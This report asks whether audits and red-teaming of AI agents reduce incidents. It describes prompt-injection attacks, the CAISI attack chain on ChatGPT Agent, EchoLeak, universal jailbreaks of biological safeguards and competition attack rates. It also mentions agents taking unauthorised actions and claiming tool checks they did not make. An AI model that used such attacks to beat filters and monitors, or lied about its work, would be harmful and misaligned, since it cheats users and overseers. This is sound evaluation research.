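# Do third-party audits and pre-deployment tests of AI systems reduce incidents?

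## What an audit of an AI agent is, and what would show that it prevents incidents

AI auditing is the examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria. It developed alongside the practice of testing systems before release, often by inviting people to attack them. Demand for both is rising. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Both practices rest on the assumption that an audited or tested system will fail less often once people use it. This is plausible, but a list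 of faults that auditors found does not establish it.

### The vocabulary, with a refund agent

An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, code or email, as well as producing text. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle its customer-service email. The agent reads each email, looks up the order, replies and, if the complaint seems justified, refunds the customer. If the same model only drafted replies for a clerk to send, and the clerk issued the refunds, the system would not be an agent.

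Researchers define agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only agents that work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls unaided, have write access to a computer and can handle loosely worded instructions. It excluded agents that do only one kind of job. The refund agent would not have qualified, although it can lose money just as the included agents can.

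An *incident* is an event in which a system in use, or under test with access to real systems, caused harm or took an action nobody authorised. If an agent refunds $4,000 on a $40 order, that is an incident even if the bank later reverses the refund. If a researcher tricks a copy of the agent into refunding play money, she has shown a fault, but no incident has occurred. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products as incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also records these attacks, but marks separately whether any real party suffered a consequence.

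Before the shop switches the agent on, the supplier runs 500 old complaints through it and compares its decisions with those of the human staff. This is a *pre-deployment test*, which is any test done before release. The supplier may also pay people to try to trick the agent. Testing by deliberate attack is called *red-teaming*. A tester might hide white text in an email, telling the agent that a supervisor has already approved a full refund. This is a *prompt injection*, which places instructions in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker. If 12 of 400 such emails produce a refund, the *attack success rate* is 3%.

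A *third-party audit* is an examination against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor operates the system. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, uses a stricter definition, in which contractors hired by the company are second-party auditors and only people with no contract with the company are third parties. When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, marketed a study as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several pymetrics employees were co-authors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on access, and uses the term "frontier AI auditing" only for work based on deep, secure access to non-public information.

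An audit's *scope* is the set of components, versions and risks that the auditor examined. An audit of the refund agent might cover version 3.1, emails in English and attacks from customers, but leave out the payment software. Limited time can also narrow the scope. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that it had received four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model and had cut back the assessment, NPR reported. The same report cited a voluntary standard among evaluators under which at least 20 business days are often necessary. A *certificate*, which is a document stating that an auditor found a system or company to meet a named standard, cannot cover more than the audit's scope.

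### From a finding to an incident that never happens

Suppose the auditor discovers that the white-text trick works. For this to spare the shop an incident, four things have to be true:

1. The auditor finds the fault.
2. The developer repairs it.
3. The repair survives in the version that people use.
4. The fault would otherwise have caused harm.

Suppose auditors find 70% of the faults that hidden text can exploit, the supplier repairs 80% of those, and 75% of the repairs are still in place six months later. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of such faults that are gone, which is 42%. If hidden text would have caused all of the shop's wrongful refunds, and each fault an equal share of them, incidents fall by 42%. If it would have caused a tenth of them, incidents fall by about 4%, even though the auditor's report would be the same.

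There is good evidence that audits can find faults. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities (Charnock et al.).

Repairs are harder for outsiders to see because companies seldom publish what they did about a finding, though one evaluator described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before release. A repair that looks sensible also doesn't always work. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as offline simulations, ran five current models on them, and then tested remedies. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Restating the rule that the agent should follow did not prevent most of the harm.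 A supplier who responded to an audit by adding a sterner line to the refund agent's instructions could therefore honestly report the fault as fixed when it wasn't, and only a retest would reveal the mistake.

After the audit, the supplier may move the agent to a newer model, or the shop may let it read attachments. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Such changes can also help. When Wang and colleagues ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused no harm in five simulations where at least four of the earlier models had repeated the reported mistake. But no audit of the earlier models could have guaranteed that result, and the next model may bring back an old fault.

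The fourth condition gets the least attention, and judging by the catalogues, it should get more. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks that Wang and colleagues collected, 76 were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 2 were prompt injections and 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The refund agent would make a similar mistake if it paid in pounds a sum that the customer had stated in yen. On these figures, red teams have focused on prompt injection, which seldom causes the harm.

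That reading needs some caution, because the other large catalogue does not support it. For generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the counts Kumar and colleagues publish add up to 81 records of real harm, including 44 attacks in the wild and 34 failures without an adversary. Attacks therefore account for over half of the harm records in that catalogue, compared with about a seventh in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The two catalogues differ in scope. Wang and colleagues start in 2025 and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, while Kumar and colleagues go back to 2022. Kumar and colleagues' employer also sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Even by their count, a test made only of hostile inputs would not cover the 34 failures without an adversary. They examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases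 for agents, and found that every case contained an attacker.

A catalogue also cannot show whether finding a fault prevented an incident, because an incident that did not happen leaves no record. Kumar and colleagues list 199 records that became public through responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first. Real harm followed in 2. Supporters of audits can count the other 197 as prevented incidents, while sceptics can argue that no criminal would have bothered to exploit those faults.

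### Three kinds of evidence

People who argue for audits tend to slide between three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Three claims about audits and tests need different evidence. The first is that tests find faults, which a report listing 14 ways to cheat a refund agent is enough to prove. The second is that tests predict failures, so that agents that do badly in the test also do badly in use. Showing this requires measuring the same agents in the test and later in the shops that use them. The third, which matters most to a buyer or an insurer, is that audits reduce incidents. Proving it requires comparing shops whose agents were audited with similar shops whose agents were not.

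How well a test predicts losses doesn't show whether it prevents them. If nobody acts on the results, even a test that predicts losses perfectly will prevent none. If the supplier fixes every fault the test finds, the test may prevent losses, but its scores won't predict the remaining ones, because those will come from faults it missed.

Evaluators themselves are wary of using test results to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results about behaviour outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that users and surroundings keep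 changing after release, so some of the most consequential behaviour appears only then.

Part of the trouble is plain arithmetic, which Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, works out. Let an agent make repeated attempts at a task. On each attempt there is a chance $e$ that it does something outside its permitted limits, and a total chance $h$ that the run ends in any way at all, whether by success, by a safe stop or by such an escape. If those chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within $K$ attempts is

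$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

Suppose the refund agent faces a difficult case in which each attempt has a 1% chance of ending properly and a 1% chance of ending in an unauthorised refund, so that $h$ is 2%. A test that allows ten attempts will record a failure rate of 9%, while a shop that allows the same agent a hundred attempts will see 43%. The rate $e$ is how often the agent tries something out of bounds multiplied by how often its surroundings let the attempt succeed. A test against payment software that blocks every refund above $200 therefore reveals little about a shop whose software blocks nothing. Bouke reviewed 102 published evaluations of agent safety and found none that reported everything needed to estimate this model; 79 of them did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing.

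Wang and colleagues instead started with reported incidents and built simulations to match. They paired each simulation with a version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. So a test can capture the cause of a real incident, at least after someone has described the incident. The team's headline figure, that it reproduced 89% of 108 cases, includes 39 that it reproduced only with older or weaker models or after changing the simulation. The runs don't measure how often agents meet such hazards in actual use, so they can't forecast incidents.

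### Why audited and unaudited agents are hard to compare

The obvious way to test whether audits reduce incidents is to compare incident counts in a group of audited agents and a group of unaudited ones. Several factors can bias this comparison, and not all in the same direction.

*Selection bias* arises when the suppliers that buy audits already had a different risk of incidents from those that don't. Suppose there are 100 careful suppliers, whose agents each have a 5% chance of an incident in a year, and 100 careless ones, whose agents each have a 10% chance. Audits have no effect, but 80 of the careful suppliers buy one and only 20 of the careless do. The incident rate would be 6% in the audited group and 9% in the unaudited group, so someone comparing the two could wrongly conclude that audits cut incidents by a third.

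The bias can equally make audits look less effective than they are. A shop may order an audit because its agent has already paid out money it should not have, or because the agent handles large sums and an insurer requires an audit. Complaints sometimes prompt audits in other fields, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) includes such audits in its review of designs from outside AI. In these cases the audited group starts out worse than the unaudited group and may still look worse after the audits have helped.

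Audits also change how many incidents people notice. Before its audit, the shop has ten wrongful refunds a year and catches three. The auditor makes the supplier keep proper logs and fix some faults. The true number then falls to six, but the shop catches five of them, so recorded wrongful refunds rise from three to five. Something like this happens across the industry. Kumar and colleagues point out that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry, while controls that work seldom get reported. One diligent source can also add many records. A single research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main group.

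Finally, a count of incidents means little without a *denominator*, the amount of use to divide it by. An agent with ten wrongful refunds in a million emails has one tenth the error rate of an agent with two in 20,000. The public catalogues don't include usage figures. The number of eligible incidents that Wang and colleagues found rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and those without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, or many more of them may be in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, compares incidents with usage, but with a long list of reservations. Press attention grows with use, which inflates the count, but single failures stop being news as AI becomes routine, which reduces it. The researchers suspect that the second effect is much stronger, but they can't confirm it.

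### How many agents a fair comparison would need

Random assignment would address selection bias. An insurer could, for instance, draw lots to decide which customers get an audit this year and which wait until next year. It would first have to work out how many customers the trial needs.

Suppose 10% of unaudited agents have an incident in a year and an audit really does halve that to 5%. The usual conventions ask for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference, in either direction, where none exists (two-sided significance). With $p_1 = 0.10$, $p_2 = 0.05$ and their average $\bar p = 0.075$, the number of agents in each group is

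$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 435.$$

That makes 870 agents, with about 43 incidents expected in one group and 22 in the other. A smaller study would probably miss this difference, even though it would be large enough to matter to most buyers.

This calculation assumes favorable conditions. If incidents are rarer, and an audit cuts them from 1% to 0.5%, each group needs about 4,700 agents. If the shops fail to notice half of their incidents, the observed rates become 5% and 2.5%, and the requirement rises to roughly 900 agents per group. The formula also treats the agents as independent, which they are not, because nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). If a flaw in one model breaks a hundred agents on the same day, those failures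 count as closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

### What incident databases count

Without an experiment, researchers rely on public records. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit press reports. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all from English-language reports. In the same paper, one prolific submitter described dropping an incident when the articles stopped being interesting or time ran out.

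An incident has to pass through a series of filters to enter such a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these filters as a funnel. If an AI issues a refund that is £30 short, the customer has to notice the error and blame the AI rather than a clerk. A record has to survive and reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definitions. If half the cases passed at each of these six filters, one in 64 would get in. The cases that do tend to be sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by an AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which surveyed 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms that build up slowly, such as dependency, rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

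Incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking firms, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 incidents with listed companies' disclosures to US regulators. Its data link OpenAI, which is unlisted, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. OpenAI is also among the developers that outsiders test most. This doesn't show that testing causes incidents, though a naive comparison would suggest it.

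Included reports can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could open and had to correct 76, usually to fix a number, date or model name. Two contradicted their sources. In one of these, headlines blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

These catalogues can still show which kinds of failure occur, and so which kinds a test has left out. Kumar and colleagues offer their registry for this purpose and state that it cannot be used to estimate failure rates or determine whether controls work. For 390 of its 487 records, the source contains no information about how any safeguard performed.

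### The comparison nobody has published

Comparing audited agents with unaudited ones requires knowing which agents have been audited. Staufer and colleagues checked their 30 products for third-party testing, as of 31 December 2025, and found it documented for three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For 23, they found no information about any such testing. Disclosures can also lack detail. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that ran penetration tests on its Breeze product but gives no method or results. The developers of 25 of the 30 products had published no internal safety results. The team used public documents and wrote to the companies, but only four replied with substantive comments, so the count surely misses some private audits.

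That count stops at the end of 2025, and outside scrutiny has since deepened at a few of the largest developers. METR's work at Anthropic came in March 2026, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. But Charnock and colleagues observe that most third-party evaluations still examine a model through an external interface before release. So somebody may have tested the model inside the shop's refund agent without testing the agent itself.

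Staufer and colleagues' survey lists eight products with known incidents or security concerns. They include one of the three products with documented outside testing (ChatGPT) and seven of the other 27, which is a third of the first group and about a quarter of the second. These figures are worthless as evidence about audits because three products are too few, those three are among the most heavily used and closely watched in the world, and nobody has adjusted the figures for usage or any other measure of exposure.

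A search of research preprints found no study comparing the incident rates of audited and unaudited AI agents. In 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?* found no consensus among policymakers and practitioners on whether algorithmic audits are effective, and the 2026 agent catalogues lack the data needed to produce one. For now, the evidence has to come from tests of particular AI systems whose later record is known, and from fields with a longer history of inspection. For example, researchers have compared audited and unaudited smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain.

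## Outside attackers against AI agents: ChatGPT Agent and the public competitions

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run commands on a computer and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. Two government institutes and several private groups attacked it, some before the release and some after. OpenAI published more about their findings and its repairs than most developers do, so the case is useful for checking how far public evidence can link finding a fault to preventing an incident.

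### Two flaws in a released product

Several cybersecurity organisations tried to hijack the agent with prompt injections before its release, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI withheld their methods to avoid helping future attackers, but published scores for the underlying model. On artificial web pages, the model ignored planted instructions 99.5% of the time. When the planted instructions told it to retrieve sensitive data and send it out, the model resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent.

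OpenAI therefore released the product knowing that the model alone would fail a third of its hardest injection test. It relied on other layers to catch those failures, including automated monitors, requests for the user's confirmation, and a mode that pauses the agent if the user looks away while it is working in, say, a bank account.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, also had early access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's team used that access to learn how the system was built, then later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team at first thought that other security measures made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection through outside material, and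 the combined attack worked about half the time.

Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the chain to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

Pre-deployment testing did not stop these flaws from reaching the public, even though specialists had attacked the agent before release and CAISI had seen it early. The case is much more favorable to outside testing after release, because OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. By then the product had already been open to attack for some time, probably two weeks or less, since OpenAI dates the work to July.

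The details all come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for specifics.

### Rounds of attack and repair on the biological safeguards

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's systems from helping someone make a biological weapon. It looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods that get past a system's safeguards on many forbidden requests.

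OpenAI gave the team far more access than a criminal would have. The team could read the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and switch off individual defences to test the others. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

UK AISI then attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. Four such rounds before ChatGPT Agent's release produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August, and by then UK AISI had filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain the classifiers that screen conversations, and others exposed configuration errors that let harmful material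 in or out unscreened.

Other outsiders tested the same safeguards before release. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI patched each of these submissions or decided on review that the content was permissible. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all layers of defence. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning.

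The UK work comes closer than CAISI's to showing that repairs held, because the same attackers tried again after each one. OpenAI reports that, towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably have lost their account. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. UK AISI's own statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the deep access but gives no results.

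In a December 2025 review of the leading systems it had tested, UK AISI found that safeguards had improved but that every system could still be bypassed in some way (UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025)).

### What the record leaves out

OpenAI has documented two of the four conditions for an audit to prevent an incident, the finding and the repair, for both institutes' work. The only evidence that repairs lasted covers the biological safeguards, up to August 2025. A search found no published retest of CAISI's attack chain, so outsiders can't tell whether later versions of the product kept the fix.

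Nobody knows whether the flaws CAISI found would have led to harm. An attacker would have had to find both vulnerabilities, notice that a hijack made them usable, and then get a logged-in user's agent to read the malicious content. CAISI did this with experts in two fields and prior knowledge of the architecture. A criminal group might have needed a year, or might never have tried. The question is even harder for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that many years without one would be weak evidence that any particular safeguard works.

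Neither institute's work includes a count of attacks on users before and after the repairs. The case therefore supports the claim that outside attackers find serious faults in AI agents and that a willing developer can fix them quickly, but it doesn't show whether those fixes reduced incidents.

### EchoLeak: a flaw found without an invitation

Outsiders also find flaws in products without being asked to test them. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an attacker send an email containing instructions that Copilot would later read and follow. Copilot would then leak private data from the user's session without the user clicking on anything.

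Microsoft had anticipated this general kind of attack. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), Copilot had a filter for prompt injections, a mechanism that removed links, and a list of approved web domains, and the attack got past each in turn. CAISI's attack chain against ChatGPT Agent similarly combined weaknesses that each looked harmless alone. An auditor who examined one component at a time could have missed both attacks, so whether an audit covers the assembled product matters a good deal for agents.

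Microsoft took about five months to complete the repair. It received the report in January 2025 and had a first fix by April, but more problems surfaced in May, according to The Decoder. Early attempts to block the attack's routes through the affected apps failed, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft and Aim announced the completed repair in June. An auditor who checked in April whether Microsoft had responded to the finding could have recorded it as fixed about two months too early.

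There is no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but he had no evidence of anyone targeting them. On 14 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "Exploitation: none" in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

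Microsoft's statement is more reassuring if an attack would have left traces. With ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, the theft left no evidence on the customer's network. The researchers wrote in their report, which The Record quoted, that a business customer would have found the theft nearly impossible to detect. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can see more than its customers can, so its statement carries some weight, although the company is assessing its own product.

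The flaw CAISI found was fixed in a day, while the one Aim found took five months. Because the flaws differed in difficulty and the companies were different, this gap doesn't show that inviting testers in speeds up repairs. In June 2026 the security company Zenity reported AgentForger, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents that allowed a hidden agent to carry out instructions an attacker had emailed to it. OpenAI fixed it between 4 and 8 June, as Townsend reported for SecurityWeek, so a repair can be quick without a standing partnership. The flaw appeared in a newer product nearly a year after CAISI's work, which suggests that patching one agent does little to protect the next.

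### Two competitions with prizes

The largest body of evidence on how often attacks work comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions and sells AI security services. Participants attack AI agents through a website for cash prizes. The agents have simulated tools, so a successful attack is not an incident.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition of March and April 2025. Participants could attack an agent directly in conversation or plant instructions in material it would read. In one scenario, a medical clerk's assistant had to refuse to reveal other patients' records. UK AISI was the main sponsor and ruled on disputed results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a later competition that allowed only planted instructions.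 An attack there usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The 2025 figures for each model come from Gray Swan (2025).

| | 2025 competition | March 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
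| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Range between models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The two overall rates are close, but that doesn't show that security stayed the same, because the models, participants, scenarios and definition of success all changed in between.

Every model in both competitions failed at least once, but the differences between models were large. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, stresses these differences in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In the 2026 paper, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the ranking, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, but with only 13 models, they could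 not rule out chance.

The 2026 competition was not independent of the vendors. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design, and people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's models performed best. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants and listed the models in a different random order for each participant, so it is hard to see how anyone could have steered the attacks towards a competitor.

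Buyers comparing attack success rates also need to know what the successes were divided by, because a supplier could truthfully quote a low or a high rate from the same competition. The 2025 competition produced a rate of 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues also report an average of 12.7% per user session. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and request a ruling only if it looked promising. Dividing the 8,648 successes by the 67,634 requests gives 12.8%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts.

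### Where the figure of nearly 100% comes from

In the 2025 paper, ten queries were enough to make most models break nearly all of the rules tested. The 3.4% success rate does not contradict this result, because it covers a different set of attacks.

After the competition, Zou and colleagues collected successful attacks, filtered them with a stricter automated judge, and kept up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. This left 4,700 attacks, which they ran against 19 models. Each of these attacks had already succeeded against at least one model, whereas the 1.8 million attempts in the competition included those that failed.

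The scoring raises the figure further, because a model fails on a behaviour if any one of the ten queries succeeds. With a single query, models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours. If we take 40% as typical and treat the queries as independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%.

The result still matters, because real attackers share and reuse what works. The selected attacks also succeeded against two models that had not been in the competition. But the result measures how well an agent resists attacks already known to work, and reading it as an average attacker's success rate would greatly overstate the danger.

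The same caution applies to CAISI's 50%, which is the success rate of a single finished attack that experts had spent time perfecting. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over about 12,000 attempts, including clumsy ones and early drafts. The two figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT Agent was a hundred times easier to hijack.

### What repetition does to a small rate

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until one remembers that sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

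$$P(n) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. At 8.5%, the highest rate in the 2026 paper, six attempts give the attacker about a 40% chance.

How much a shop gains from fixing a flaw found in an audit depends on the damage a single successful attack can do. Suppose the supplier of the online shop's refund agent halves the success rate of attacks on it, from 0.5% to 0.25%. Over 500 attempts, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 2.5 to 1.25. If each success costs the shop one wrongful refund, its losses also halve. But if one success is enough to steal the whole customer database, the formula gives a much smaller improvement, with the chance of theft falling only from 92% to 71%. The supplier would have to cut the original rate by nine tenths, to 0.05%, to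 bring that chance down to 22%.

### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same odds, which the competition data contradict in several ways.

An average success rate combines easy and hard targets. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24. Suppose those 24 are impossible and the attempts were spread evenly. The success rate in each of the 13 vulnerable scenarios would then average about 1.4%, and at least one of 500 attempts there would almost certainly succeed. For a scenario picked at random, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 35%, compared with the 92% that the simple formula gives. Zero successes do not prove a rate of zero, and the section on driverless cars explains what one can conclude from them.

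When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time for the Claude and GPT model families. Someone who has found one working attack on such a model can therefore expect much better odds on the next try than 0.5%. Five families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios with only small changes of wording, and four participants wrote all the attacks in four of those families. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For a shop, the average rate may matter less than whether one of these people, or someone who has copied them, targets it.

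Some attacks also worked across products. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the other models almost never worked on Opus, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did. A tester with a limited budget might therefore do best to borrow attacks that have beaten the most resistant models.

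Yet the total number of successes on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of successful attacks, at least within a few weeks. Successes on individual models sometimes jumped when someone found a template that worked widely.

### What the rest of the product adds

The 2026 rates come from models with much of their usual protection removed. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen inputs and outputs, and turned off extended reasoning on most models. Participants could read the conversation leading up to their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a criminal writing to the refund agent would normally have to guess both. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single planted message, not as estimates of how often real attacks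 happen. The bound does not cover attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which they did not test.

A live product can cut an attacker off. The previous section's formula for an agent's repeated attempts also applies to attackers. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the campaign. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 20%, even with unlimited attempts. Without the alarm, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 92%.

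This helps most when the attacker needs an account with the vendor. Someone must be logged in to try to extract biological instructions from ChatGPT Agent, so a ban sets them back. But an attacker who emails the refund agent can change address after every message, or buy the same product and practice on it privately until the attack works.

Other defences limit what a successful hijack can do. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT Agent asked the user to confirm every financial transaction. It asked for confirmation of 91% of consequential actions overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. If a refund agent needs a clerk's approval for refunds above $200, attackers could hijack it often and still take little money.

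If a model lets through 0.5% of attacks and a filter lets through 10%, the two together let through 0.05% only if their failures are unrelated. EchoLeak and CAISI's chain both beat several layers at once because they were designed to. Competitions that attack bare models are useful for comparing models and cost little per attempt. A shop that wants to know its own exposure needs someone to attack the whole agent, with its filters and payment limits in place.

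### Whether repairs hold when attackers return

Vendors that sponsored the competitions received attack data to help improve their models. Later rounds could show whether the models improved, and Dziemian and colleagues announced that they would try to hold one every quarter. A search in October 2026 found no published results from a later round.

Their paper does include one before-and-after comparison. They ran the same 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on the old model and 16% on the new one. That looks like real progress, and using identical attacks makes the comparison stronger.

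But some of those attacks had been chosen because they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet tailored any to Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favours the newer model. The paper cites research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got through it easily after earlier tests had recorded an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI still describes prompt injection as an open challenge in its account of securing its browser agent. A supplier who reruns last year's attacks learns only whether those attacks still work. To find out whether the refund agent has become harder to cheat, the supplier has to let people attack the repaired version, with time to adapt and a reason to try.

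## GPT-5.4: failure rates predicted before release and measured after it

Attack tests measure how an AI system behaves when someone is trying to break it. Most chatbot users are not, so developers also need to know how often a model will misbehave in ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimates this before a release by replaying users' conversations with an older model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on OpenAI's chat models. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, fixed their forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, before looking at its behaviour in use, so the study provides direct evidence on whether tests predict failures.

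### Replaying old conversations

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the cheapest train to Leeds, and GPT-5.2 answered. The simulation deletes that answer and gives GPT-5.4 the same conversation up to the question. If GPT-5.4 claims to have checked a timetable when it hasn't, that counts as one case of lying about tools. The full method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
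2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Another AI model counts the instances of each kind of misbehaviour, following written instructions for each. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, because the user's real next message responded to the old model. In early trials, simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates.

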